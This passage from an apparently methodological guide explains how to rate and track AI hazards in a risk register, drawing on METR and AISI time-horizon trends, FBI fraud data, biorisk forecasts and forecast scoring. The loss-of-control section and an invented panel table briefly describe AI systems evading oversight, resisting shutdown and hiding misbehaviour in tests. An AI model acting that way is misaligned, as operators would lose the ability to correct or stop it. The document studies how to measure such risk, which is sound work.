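Access to capable models can also change. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone can run and alter it, and the developer can't repair its safeguards afterwards. In 2026 AISI found that the strongest open-weight model for cyber tasks, GLM-5.2, was four to seven months behind the leading closed models. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. A shrinking gap gives criminals each new ability sooner, in a form nobody can withdraw, even if the leading models improve no faster.

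### Explaining a changed rating

ICD 203, the American intelligence standard, has a rule that would help distinguish a revised estimate from a change in the hazard. Analysts must state whether their main judgements agree with those in earlier reports, differ from them or cover a topic for the first time. If a judgement has changed, they must explain what new information or different reasoning changed it. ODNI allows a short explanation but warns against boilerplate.

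Suppose the likelihood of voice-cloning fraud in a register rises from 2% to 4%. There are several possible explanations. "Criminals began targeting our payroll staff in March" is new information about a change in the hazard. "We found attempts that last year's records had missed" is new information about a hazard that may not have changed. "We now think staff are easier to fool than we assumed" is a change in reasoning. "We now count losses under £50,000" is a change in the definition of the event, so the two percentages aren't comparable. Without a one-line explanation, a reader will probably assume that criminals have become more active.

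ODNI makes an exception for recurring products such as daily crisis reports, whose writers needn't mention that a judgement is unchanged. A register shouldn't copy that exception, because an entry that hasn't changed for a year may have been checked every quarter or not opened at all, and readers need the date of the last review to know which. A review can also change the confidence but not the rating, as happened with Britain's assessments of the BA.2 variant.

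Conservation biologists have a more developed system. The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) publishes the Red List, which assigns each species a category for its risk of extinction, such as Least Concern or Critically Endangered. A separate field gives the population trend as increasing, stable, decreasing or unknown. The California condor population once fell below 30 and is now increasing because conservationists have bred and released birds, but the species is still Critically Endangered. The house sparrow is decreasing but is of Least Concern, so the trends alone would wrongly suggest that it is at greater risk than the condor.

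The trend can affect the category, but it does so through a published rule. A species that has lost at least 30% of its population within ten years or three generations, whichever is longer, will usually qualify as Vulnerable even if millions remain. Readers can still see the trend for themselves.

When a species changes category, IUCN assessors record whether the change is "genuine", meaning that its situation has really improved or worsened. Other reasons for a change include better information, a corrected mistake, new criteria and a decision to split one species into two. The IUCN's index of extinction risk over time counts only genuine changes. If a new survey shows that a species was already Endangered ten years ago, the compilers correct the old category and don't record a decline.

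An AI hazard register can report a trend by re-rating last year's entry using this year's knowledge and method. The entry might then read, "Last year 2% as published, 4% in hindsight; this year 4%." The published estimate has doubled, but the trend is flat because both years are rated 4% on the same basis.

### Counting reports instead of harms

Trends in actual harm matter most to a register, but they are hard to measure because assessors usually count reports. If 100 frauds happen in one year and 120 in the next, while the share that reaches a database rises from 20% to 45%, the number of recorded frauds rises from 20 to 54.

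| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frauds | 100 | 120 | up 20% |
| Share reported | 20% | 45% | 2.25 times as high |
| Records | 20 | 54 | up 170% |

The growth in records equals the growth in events multiplied by the growth in the reporting rate, here 1.2 × 2.25 = 2.7. Somebody who sees only the bottom row can't separate the two factors. If the reporting rate had stayed at 20%, the 54 records would mean 270 frauds, an increase of 170%. If it had reached 60%, they would mean 90 frauds, a fall of 10%.

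Under-reporting distorts a trend only if the share of incidents reported changes. If frauds rose from 100 to 120 and 20% of them reached the database in both years, the records would go from 20 to 24, which is the correct 20% rise. For AI incidents, there are many reasons to expect the reported share to change. A new law may oblige companies to report, journalists may take more interest, or victims may learn to recognise a cloned voice. The OECD's monitor, which draws on news coverage, would register all of these as more incidents. Changes in filing can also distort a trend. Given the one-domain rule that Michaels and colleagues describe, if staff began filing cloned-voice scams under fraud instead of misinformation, misinformation would seem to improve and fraud to get worse.

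Police statistics show how much a change in recording can affect a trend. In 2014 government inspectors estimated that police in England and Wales were failing to record about 19% of the crimes reported to them. Forces then tightened their procedures, and recorded violence rose steeply for several years. The national crime survey, which asks a sample of the public about crimes they have experienced, including those they didn't report, showed no matching rise. A survey that asked a fresh sample of companies the same questions about AI fraud each year would be more useful than another database of press reports.

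Until such surveys exist, assessors can estimate the reported share by comparing two databases, a method ecologists use to count animals. Suppose a separate list has 40 frauds, and 18 of them are also in the database of 54 records. The database then covers about 45% of frauds, so the total is about 54 ÷ 0.45 = 120. This works only if the lists are independent. Two lists that rely on the same newspapers will overlap too much, which makes coverage look higher than it is and the estimated total too low. If the excess overlap is proportionally the same every year, though, the trend is unaffected.

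A count can mislead, as it does with software vulnerabilities, the flaws that attackers can use to break into a system. More than 100,000 had entered the public record in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for all of 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. VulnCheck, the security firm that supplied the figures, attributes most of the surge to AI. But the share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

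Most of the extra records describe newly found flaws that were already in the software. Finding them can make people safer if the owners fix them before attackers notice. But the share of flaws exploited stayed at 1.4%, so when the total doubled, the number exploited doubled too, to roughly 1,400 from fewer than 700 the year before. The 1.4% may still change, because attackers have had little time to use the newest flaws and defenders don't detect every attack. A register that tracks "software vulnerabilities" should therefore pick one quantity. For a company deciding how often to install updates, the number of exploited flaws is more useful than the total or the percentage.

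The choice of denominator can also reverse a trend. If frauds rise by 20% while the number of calls made with voice-cloning tools doubles, frauds per call fall by 40%. A regulator deciding whether the tools are getting safer needs the number of frauds per call, while a bank budgeting for losses needs the total.

Small counts can rise by luck. The company in the earlier example had two attempted frauds last year and nine this year. If the underlying rate hadn't changed, each of the eleven attempts would have been equally likely to fall in either year, and nine or more would have landed in the second year about 3% of the time. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation. A rise from four attempts to eight is weaker evidence of a change, though it looks almost as worrying, because an unchanged rate would put eight or more of the twelve in the second year about 19% of the time. Neither calculation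 rules out a change in reporting, such as one caused by a training course that taught staff to notice the calls.

### Choosing the baseline date

Trends in what models can do avoid the reporting problem, since testers run the tests themselves. The best-known of these comes from METR, a research non-profit that measures AI systems against human working time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, has an AI system attempt all the tasks, and fits a curve that relates the system's chance of success to the human time. In the standard version the curve has the form

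log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a − b × log(t),

where p is the probability of success, t is the human time, and a and b are numbers fitted for each system. The system's 50% time horizon is the value of t at which p is one half. A horizon of two hours means that the system succeeds about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours. It doesn't mean that the system can work unsupervised for two hours, a misreading that METR (2026) corrected in a note on the method's limitations.

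Time horizons have grown roughly exponentially, so METR reports their growth as a doubling time. METR (2026) recalculated the doubling time in January with a larger set of tasks, and the result depended heavily on the start date chosen for the trend line.

| Trend measured from | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth in a year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
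| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

The final column is 2^(365/d), where d is the doubling time in days. All three rows describe the same technology, so an assessor could alarm or reassure readers by choosing among them, without writing anything false. Other testers see the same pattern. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research put the doubling time for offensive cyber skills at 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024.

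The later baselines give faster growth at least partly because progress has sped up. By METR's count, horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after its original paper, whereas the paper's seven-month doubling time implied growth of about 2.4 times. But a line fitted to two years of data rests on few models, and one unusual release can change its slope. Where the growth rate seems to be changing, a register can give both a long and a recent baseline, so that readers can see the acceleration without having to trust the assessor's choice of start date.

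### When the measurement changes

METR's January recalculation also changed its time-horizon estimates for models that had not changed. The estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214, and the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. These are revisions in the strict sense, because METR had altered its tasks and, to a lesser extent, the software that runs them.

Comparing figures from before and after the change can exaggerate progress. GPT-5's old figure was 138 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5's new figure is 320, which suggests that the best horizon grew 2.3 times. On the new tasks, GPT-5's figure is 214 minutes, so the growth is 1.5 times. METR avoided this error by re-estimating 14 models, much as the IUCN corrects its old categories. Anyone who changes a register's method should likewise re-rate a few old entries under the new method before drawing any trend arrows.

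The trend can be much more reliable than the figures it connects. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a re-analysis by a pseudonymous writer, allowed for the uncertainty in METR's human times, including failed attempts and tasks that no human finished. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were systematically too high or too low. As with under-reporting, an error that multiplies every figure by the same amount cancels when one figure is divided by another. METR may have used stronger people on the harder tasks, which could distort the doubling time too, and the public data aren't enough to check this.

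Equal proportional increases in time horizon also don't always represent equal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, tasks hardly got harder for the AI systems as they got longer for people. A jump in horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold. So if horizons double faster in one period than in another, an assessor can't conclude that the underlying ability grew faster by the same proportion.

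### Tests that models have outgrown

AISI applies METR's method to cyber security, with a stricter standard of 80% success. In November 2025 it estimated that horizons were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised that to 4.7 months, counting from the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024. Over a year, the first rate multiplies the horizon by 2.8 and the second by 5.9. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did substantially better than either rate implied. When AISI published *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* in May, it couldn't tell whether these were isolated jumps or the start of a faster trend.

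More data might not have helped, because the tests had become too easy. AISI's longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. Without some failures, the fitted curve can't show where success drops below 80%, so the horizon could be almost any large number. METR had the same difficulty and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the task set it used before November. Of the 31 tasks in that set that take eight hours or longer, METR had timed people on only five and estimated the times for the rest.

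Test scores flatten as models approach the maximum, so a hurried assessor may draw a level arrow for an ability that is still growing. Assessors should note in the entry when the leading models are close to that maximum.

Harsher test conditions would delay the problem, and in a sense AISI already imposes them. It limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the units of text that a model processes, so that results remain comparable over time. Without the limit, success rates are too high to calculate a horizon. AISI acknowledges that the limit understates what the models can do, since in its larger simulated networks they were still improving at 100 million tokens. The same figure can therefore be a good basis for the trend arrow, which requires constant conditions, but a poor one for the likelihood percentage, which requires realistic conditions.

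Harder tests are the lasting remedy, but they may measure something slightly different. METR's update of 20 November 2026 added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Exponential gains continued on tasks whose answers a computer can check, as in coding. Models did worse on work that needed judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The update itself, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), concludes that abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. A single arrow for "AI capability" would average fast progress on some tasks with slower progress on others,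 so a register needs to state the kind of task.

### An index that merges two trends

Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, runs a platform that tracks models from 15 developers. It calculates a risk index for each model from its scores on tests of dangerous abilities and tests of safety, such as refusing harmful requests. Its first report, for the third quarter of 2025, found that the highest index so far had risen over the previous year by 31% for cyber attacks, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control.

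Combining ability and safety in one index makes some sense, because a capable model that reliably refuses harmful requests is less dangerous than an equally capable one that doesn't. But when the index changes, readers can't tell from it whether ability, safety or both changed. For example, if the index were the ability score multiplied by the share of harmful requests the model answers, a model that scored 60 and answered half of them would have an index of 30.

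| | Ability | Share of harmful requests answered | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60 | 1/2 | 30 |
| More capable model | 80 | 1/2 | 40 |
| Weaker safeguards | 60 | 2/3 | 40 |
| More capable model, stronger safeguards | 90 | 1/3 | 30 |

The second and third rows have the same index but call for different responses. In the last row the index hasn't moved, yet somebody who gets past the safeguards will now have a far more able assistant. Concordia AI reported ability and safety separately. Models that reason step by step scored much higher than other models on ability and about the same on safety, which suggests that ability drove much of the rise.

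The "highest index so far" can only rise or stay level. In cyber attacks, biology and chemistry, the index for the DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax families rose and then fell, but a newer model's lower index can't reduce the maximum set by an older one. A running maximum works reasonably well for ability, since open-weight models remain available after better ones appear, but badly for safeguards, which can improve. A register that uses it for the combined index could never show an improvement.

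A 50% rise in an index does not mean that anything outside the index has risen by 50%. Points on a test have no fixed relation to harm, so one more point may make no practical difference or may enable a new kind of attack. Such an index is good evidence of a trend's direction but weak evidence of its size.

### From a rising trend to a likelihood

A hazard's likelihood can rise steeply and still be low. A catastrophe with a 0.01% chance this year, doubling annually, would have only a 0.32% annual chance five years from now. A common fraud whose chance falls from 30% to 25% would still be about eighty times as likely as the catastrophe, even then.

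More convincing voice models can raise the likelihood of the voice-cloning fraud only up to a limit. In the earlier breakdown into steps, the total was 2%, with a 25% chance that the person who takes the call believes it. If voice models convinced everybody, the 25% would rise to 100% and the total to 8%, the highest it could go through that step alone. Better models might also make attempts cheaper and so more frequent, but that is a trend in use, and assessors would need separate evidence for it.

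Laboratory trends may also overstate progress in ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based estimates of time horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside their own companies. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant ratio wouldn't affect the doubling time, but Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. Four months is a short period, and Naam's comparison is with extrapolations, not METR's direct measurements, but the result is still a good reason not to copy a benchmark's doubling time into an entry about real attacks.

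People also extrapolate trends to predict when a model will reach a dangerous threshold. Suppose that models can now complete one-hour cyber tasks and that assessors are worried about 40-hour ones. Going from one hour to 40 takes about 5.3 doublings, which is 25 months at AISI's later rate of 4.7 months per doubling and 43 months at its earlier rate of eight. If the starting horizon is wrong by a factor of 2.3, as METR's may be, the predicted date moves by 1.2 doublings, or about six months at the faster rate. For distant thresholds, an error in the rate matters more than an error in the starting point, and AISI had to revise its rate within three months.

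The threshold may also be in the wrong place. Nobody has shown that attacks become much more common when a model can finish a 40-hour task rather than a 30-hour one. AISI says its curve isn't a prediction and doesn't show when AI will reach any particular level of ability, or how well that ability would work against defended systems. Its test networks had no active defenders.

Extrapolation is still better than rating next year's hazard from last year's models, which assumes that nothing will change. A reasonable compromise is to extend a trend over about one planned review interval, show the result under a fast and a slow rate, and name the signs that would show each rate to be wrong, much as ODNI asks of intelligence analysts. For cyber attacks, one such sign would be a model succeeding in a test network with active defenders.

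Assessors should include any change they expect during the forecast period in the likelihood itself. If they think fraud will double during 2027, their percentage for 2027 should include the increase. A reader who sees "20%, rising" may still raise the 20%, counting the trend twice. A short note beside the percentage, such as "allows for the expected rise", prevents this.

### Filling in the trend field

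The biodiversity panel IPBES, which does for nature roughly what the IPCC does for climate, offers a good model for the layout. Its 2019 global assessment covers 18 ways in which nature benefits people, such as pollination and clean water, and found that 14 had declined since 1970. For each one, a chart shows an arrow for the global trend, the indicators behind it, and whether the trend is consistent across regions. It also marks how certain the finding is, with terms such as "well established", "established but incomplete" and "unresolved". Readers can therefore see when two downward arrows have different support, or when a global decline isn't happening everywhere.

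An AI register needs the same things, plus a numerical rate where the data allow one. The example below shows how the field could look for AISI's cyber results, though a specialist might dispute its confidence ratings.

| Part of the field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Quantity | Longest cyber task, in expert working time, that leading models complete 80% of the time, using up to 2.5 million tokens |
| Period | Late 2024 to February 2026 |
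| Direction and rate | Rising, doubling about every 4.7 months |
| Source | AISI's own tests of successive models |
| Confidence | High in the direction, medium in the rate, low in the rate after February |
| Kind of change | More capable models; not a count of attacks |

The confidence line covers only the trend. AISI found that the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out, which supports at least medium confidence in the rate up to February. After that, the newest models score too close to the test's ceiling to give a reliable rate. An assessor could have high confidence in this upward trend and very low confidence in an estimate of the chance of a major cyber attack next year, because the tests measure ability directly but provide almost no evidence about attackers' plans.

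With a doubling time of 4.7 months, the horizon grows by about half in three months, so an annual review is too infrequent for this entry.

Where assessors have only one measurement, or two that they can't compare, they should record the trend as "unknown", as the IUCN does for species that nobody has surveyed twice. A level arrow would be wrong because it means "stable", which requires comparable evidence from two dates.

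## Three completed entries, and how to check them later

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of the British intelligence agency GCHQ that deals with cyber attacks, has published an assessment with several of the parts an entry needs. It is a useful model for entries on other hazards, partly because of what it leaves out.

### The NCSC's assessment of AI and cyber attacks

The NCSC issued *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* in May 2025. Its analysts attached a term from the British probability yardstick to nearly every judgement and printed the yardstick near the top. Here are five of the judgements, with the percentages added:

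| Judgement | Term | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| AI will make parts of cyber intrusions more effective, so attacks will become more frequent and intense | Almost certainly | about 95% or more |
| Criminals will use AI more by 2027 | Highly likely | about 80–90% |
| Critical systems will become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027, if defences lag or don't change | Realistic possibility | about 40% to just under 50% |
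| Somebody will develop fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks by 2027 | Unlikely | about 25–35% |
| Everybody will have access to AI for cyber defence by 2027 | Remote chance | up to about 5% |

The NCSC states an assumption where a judgement depends on one, as in the third row. It also limits the scope to intrusions, excluding threats such as influence operations. The direction of change is clear throughout, but the speed is not, so "more frequent" would be correct whether attacks rose by 2% or tenfold.

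None of the judgements has a confidence level. The NCSC combines classified intelligence, industry knowledge, academic work and public sources, so the 25–35% estimate for automated attacks could rest on good information about attackers' plans or on the analysts' sense of what models could do that spring. The analysts warn that "technical surprise is likely", but readers can't tell which judgements this weakens most.

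Some judgements would be hard to check. Five of the six key judgements contain "almost certainly". One of these is that keeping pace with the most advanced AI will be critical to cyber resilience for a decade, and it is hard to think of an event that would prove this wrong. To check the judgement on automated attacks, a reader would first have to decide which attacks are "advanced", and whether an attack is fully automated if a person chose the target.

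Comparing versions is also difficult. In January 2024 the NCSC said that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks over two years. In May 2025 its analysts thought it "highly likely" that AI would increase the volume and impact of intrusions by improving existing methods rather than creating new ones. The term may be weaker only because the later judgement also specifies how the increase will happen, and adding a condition can't make a claim more probable. A one-line explanation would have told readers whether the analysts had changed their minds.

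The judgement on automated attacks is now 19 months old. AISI found that the length of cyber tasks that models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. If that rate had held throughout, the length would have grown about sixteenfold since the judgement. The entry therefore needs a recent review date, though this doesn't show that such attacks are now likely, because AISI's test networks had no active defenders.

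### AI-enabled fraud

The three entries below are illustrations. Their values come from published figures, but the ranges involve judgement, and a specialist might choose different ones.

Fraud has the most data. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, which collects reports from the public, included a section on AI for the first time in its report for 2025. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, 22,364 complaints referred to AI, with losses of $893 million. The centre received 1,008,597 complaints in all, with losses of $20.877 billion, so AI featured in about 2% of complaints and 4% of losses.

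| Field | Entry | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Event | People report at least $1 billion of losses to the FBI in complaints that it counts as AI-related | A new counting rule, which would require a new event |
| Period | Calendar year 2027, with the result due around April 2028 | A change in the FBI's publication date |
| Likelihood | 80–90% (highly likely) | The total for 2026: lower if it is below $893 million, higher if it is already above $1 billion |
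| Confidence | Medium: large official dataset, but only one year of AI figures, which depend on what victims write | An audit of a sample of complaints to see which ones really involved AI |
| Trend | Unknown for AI-related losses. All reported losses rose 26% from 2024 to 2025 | A 2026 figure counted in the same way as 2025's |

AI-related losses would have to grow by about 6% a year to reach $1 billion in 2027. If they grew by 26% a year, as all reported losses did from 2024 to 2025, they would reach about $1.4 billion. The likelihood is not higher than 90% because the total depends heavily on one kind of crime. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* puts losses from AI-related investment scams at $632 million, 71% of all AI-related losses. A few police operations against investment scammers could therefore cut the total sharply.

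Good fraud data can still measure AI fraud poorly. According to Shadow AI Watch, the FBI told The Register that it identifies AI-related complaints from victims' statements and the keywords they use. Many victims of voice cloning never learn that the voice was fake, which is one reason SecureWorld (2026) calls the $893 million a floor. Keywords can also cause overcounting, because someone who lost money in a bogus "AI trading" fund may mention AI even if the criminals used none. The undercount is probably larger, but nobody can say by how much without an audit.

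Rising fraud is not enough to justify an upward arrow beside AI fraud. Complaints rose 17% from the 859,532 that Security Boulevard's *Cyber Fraud Cost Americans $17 Billion in 2025, AI Scams Make List* (2026) gives for 2024. But these complaints cover all reported online crime, and the upward trend began long before criminals had voice-cloning tools. The trend also depends on the population. AARP (2026), an American organisation for older people, reports that losses among people aged 60 and over rose by about 60% to $7.7 billion, so losses reported by everybody else must have risen by only about 12%.

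A company can't use the national entry as its own likelihood. If it is worried about voice cloning, a narrower figure would be more useful. For example, IC3, the FBI's complaint centre, lists $3 billion for "business email compromise", in which criminals typically pose as a colleague or supplier to obtain a payment. The company could ask how much of that total involved a cloned voice.

### AI-assisted biological attack

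The published numbers for this hazard are forecasts. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity for the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median estimate was 0.3%, according to the institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. It rose to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory work. Most participants didn't expect AI to do this until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025.

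If the conditional forecast is taken literally, the median expert's estimate should therefore have risen to 1.5%. But when the institute later surveyed 77 people about a similar event, the median was again 0.3%. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports that a quarter of them put the probability at 0.005% or less and a quarter at 1% or more. The second group was made up differently, and its event also included outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage, so the two surveys don't show that anybody changed their mind. Even so, they show that a register shouldn't automatically apply a conditional forecast once its condition is met.

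The second survey accompanied a randomised trial by Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology. Over eight weeks, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks, some with internet access only and others with AI models as well. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed all three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. The median forecast for the AI group's completion rate had been 27%. When 65 of the forecasters answered again after seeing the results, the median estimate of the outbreak risk fell to 0.2%. Of the 65, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them.

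| Field | Entry | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Event | People cause an epidemic, by accident or on purpose, that kills more than 100,000 | Published estimates for AI-assisted attacks alone, which would allow a narrower event |
| Period | Calendar year 2028, with the safeguards in place in December 2026 | New rules or a major weakening of safeguards |
| Likelihood | About 0.2%, or 1 in 500; range 0.005% to 1.5% (remote chance) | A repeat trial in which AI users succeed five times as often as others |
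| Confidence | No level. Limited evidence: forecasts and one trial of mid-2025 models. Low agreement: a 200-fold gap between the quartiles | Trials of current models by independent groups |
| Trend | Test scores rising, earlier than forecast; chance of an epidemic unknown | Results from the same trial in different years |

The low end of the range is the lower quartile of the later survey. The high end is 1.5%, the experts' estimate under a condition that models have since met. The forecasters said their median estimate would rise from 0.3% to 0.7% if a future trial found that 25% of AI users succeeded, compared with 5% of non-users.

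The event is broader than the hazard in the heading, because the forecasters counted laboratory accidents as well as attacks. Subtracting the 0.3% from the 1.5% also doesn't give AI's share, because the 0.3% already includes whatever help the experts expected AI to give by 2028.

The policy assumption has a large effect here too. In a scenario where AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the median expert's estimate was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% when AI companies had stronger protection against misuse and the law required sellers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. This drop is only a forecast of how well the measures would work, but a decision-maker can compare it with the cost of the measures.

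The 21% that Saeri and colleagues report for a catastrophe from "weapons and cyberattacks" looks suitable but belongs in a different entry, because it includes cyber attacks that cause $100 billion in damage. Spread over five years, it is about 4.6% a year, or 15 times the 0.3%.

### Loss of control of AI systems

Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anybody's control, for example because they can evade oversight and resist shutdown. Bengio and colleagues concluded that the systems they reviewed didn't pose an immediate risk of this, but that there wasn't enough evidence to tell how the risk would grow with more capable models. According to Inside Privacy, a legal news site, they also cautioned that experts disagree widely about how likely it is.

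The closest published estimate is the MIT-led survey's for AI misalignment, in which systems act against human goals. The survey's specialists put the chance of a catastrophe by September 2030 at about 17% under business as usual and 9% with pragmatic mitigations. Assuming a constant rate, the chances for the time remaining are about 13% and 7%.

| Field | Entry | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
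| Event | AI systems acting against human goals cause over a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable harm | An agreed test of when people have lost control, which would allow a narrower event |
| Period | December 2026 to September 2030 | A new survey with a later end date |
| Likelihood | Specialists: 7–13% (highly unlikely). Forecasting tournaments: 0.01–0.35% (remote chance), for different events. No combined figure | An AI system that keeps running despite its operators' attempts to stop it |
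| Confidence | No level. Limited evidence, low agreement | Tests that predict how models behave outside the laboratory |
| Trend | Longest software task that models complete 80% of the time: 1.5 hours in April 2026, 3.1 hours in May. No comparable series for control | Repeated measurements of how often models evade oversight in real use |

"Highly unlikely" has the National Risk Register's wider meaning here, because 7% falls in a gap between the yardstick's ranges. The event also fits the hazard imperfectly, because a misaligned system could do great harm before anybody switched it off, even if they could have done so at any time.

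The specialists may be overestimating the risk, but the forecasters may be underestimating it. At least some of the low estimates come from a 2022 tournament, held before ChatGPT's release, whose participants badly underestimated AI progress.

The trend row uses a measure of general ability because it has dates and numbers. The measure is weak evidence about control, since a model can complete long tasks and still follow instructions. In July the UN (2026) announced its panel's warning that safeguards can't keep pace with AI's capabilities. That warning is more directly about the hazard, but it gives no figure for how fast either is advancing, so it can't fill this field.

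### When a panel splits

Suppose five members of a ten-person panel put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1% and the other five put it at 20%. The mean is about 10%, and the geometric mean, which multiplies the estimates instead of adding them, is 1.4%. Nobody on the panel believes either figure, and the choice between them changes the entry about sevenfold.

Real surveys have a similar problem. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers gave the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, so "researchers say 5%" and "researchers say 16%" are both accurate. Depending on the version of the question, between 37.8% and 51.4% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome that bad, according to *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025).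 The choice of people also matters, since the audience at a Harvard event on the subject averaged 50.5% on a similar question.

A register can keep each group's estimate and add the reasoning behind it. For the invented panel, the record might look like this:

| Members | Estimate | Main reason | What would move them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1% | Operators would notice and shut the system down | A system that stays active for a week against its operators' wishes |
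| 5 | 20% | Models already hide misbehaviour in tests, and competition rewards early release | A method that reliably detects hidden goals, used by all the leading developers |

The last column is the most useful because it gives people something to look for now that bears on their disagreement about the future. Writing the reasons down can also show that the two groups have been answering different questions, in which case the keepers should define the event more clearly and ask again.

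Somebody who must act today, and who thinks the two groups equally likely to be right, should still treat the chance as about 10%. But readers need the split to apply their own weights. For example, a measure that costs 5% of the loss it would prevent is worth buying for anyone who thinks the worried group has more than about a one-in-four chance of being right.

A panel's estimates may converge over time, but that doesn't prove they are accurate. Parry and colleagues found a notably narrower spread of estimates in their second survey. By then the forecasters had seen the trial's results and one another's forecasts, so some of the agreement may come from imitation. Recording the spread from every round, not just the last, lets readers see when the agreement appeared and what prompted it.

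### Dated versions and reasons for revisions

A register that overwrites last quarter's figures can't be checked, because nobody can tell what its keepers believed before the outcome was known. Every version therefore needs a date, and every change a reason. The biological estimates would produce this log:

| Version | Median | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| First survey, 2025 | 0.3% | Starting estimate from 46 experts |
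| Second survey, before the trial's results | 0.3% | New panel of 77; event widened to include $1 trillion in damage |
| Second survey, after the results | 0.2% | Novices with AI did no better than those without |

The final fall is a revision, not a sign that the danger fell during those three months.

A panel's average forecast can change because its members change, so it helps to compare answers from the same people. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel about AI's likely impact by 2040, using a ten-level scale. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who responded both times. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

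Entries whose events prove impossible to judge should stay in the register too, because keepers who could quietly delete those could also delete entries that embarrassed them. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), from a group that monitors American democracy, keeps annulled and resolved questions visible beside the open ones.

### Scoring a record of forecasts

Mandel and Irwin (2021) point out in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* that most intelligence organisations don't track how accurate their forecasts are. An exception is the Canadian unit that put scores out of ten beside its probability words. For *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) went through the unit's reports from March 2005 to December 2011 and had outside experts establish what had happened.

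The first difficulty was finding forecasts that could be scored. The reports contained 2,315 forecasts that didn't depend on some other event. About 16% used words such as "could" or "might", which were too vague to translate into a number. Of the rest, about 20% had no clear outcome, usually because the analyst hadn't defined the event precisely enough. In total, about a third of the forecasts couldn't be scored, although professionals had written them for senior officials. After a few more exclusions, 1,514 remained.

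Those forecasts were very good, with about 94% on the correct side of 50%. Their average Brier score (lower is better) was 0.074, compared with 0.240 for giving every event the overall average probability. The analysts' main fault was excessive caution. Events they rated 7.5 out of 10 happened often enough that 9 would have been more accurate. Moving each forecast to a more extreme point on the scale cut the typical gap between the forecasts and how often the events happened from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6.

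Easy questions may explain part of this success. Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, questioned Mandel and Barnes's comparison with an earlier study in which political experts did much worse, because the two studies weren't alike. A follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, examined 3,622 forecasts, of which 2,013 could be scored. It again found that the forecasts were accurate but too cautious, and it found no support for the idea that the topics were easy.

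A hazard register shouldn't copy Mandel and Barnes's correction, which changed a forecast of 1 in 10 to zero. That worked on average for the unit's questions, but in a register it would erase a 10% chance of catastrophe. They advise other organisations to study their own forecasts before adjusting them.

The way to do that is a calibration table, which groups forecasts by stated probability and compares each group with what happened. This one uses invented results for a register with 140 resolved forecasts:

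| Stated chance | Forecasts | Events expected | Events that happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 2 | 4 |
| 30% | 40 | 12 | 11 |
| 60% | 30 | 18 | 17 |
| 90% | 50 | 45 | 37 |

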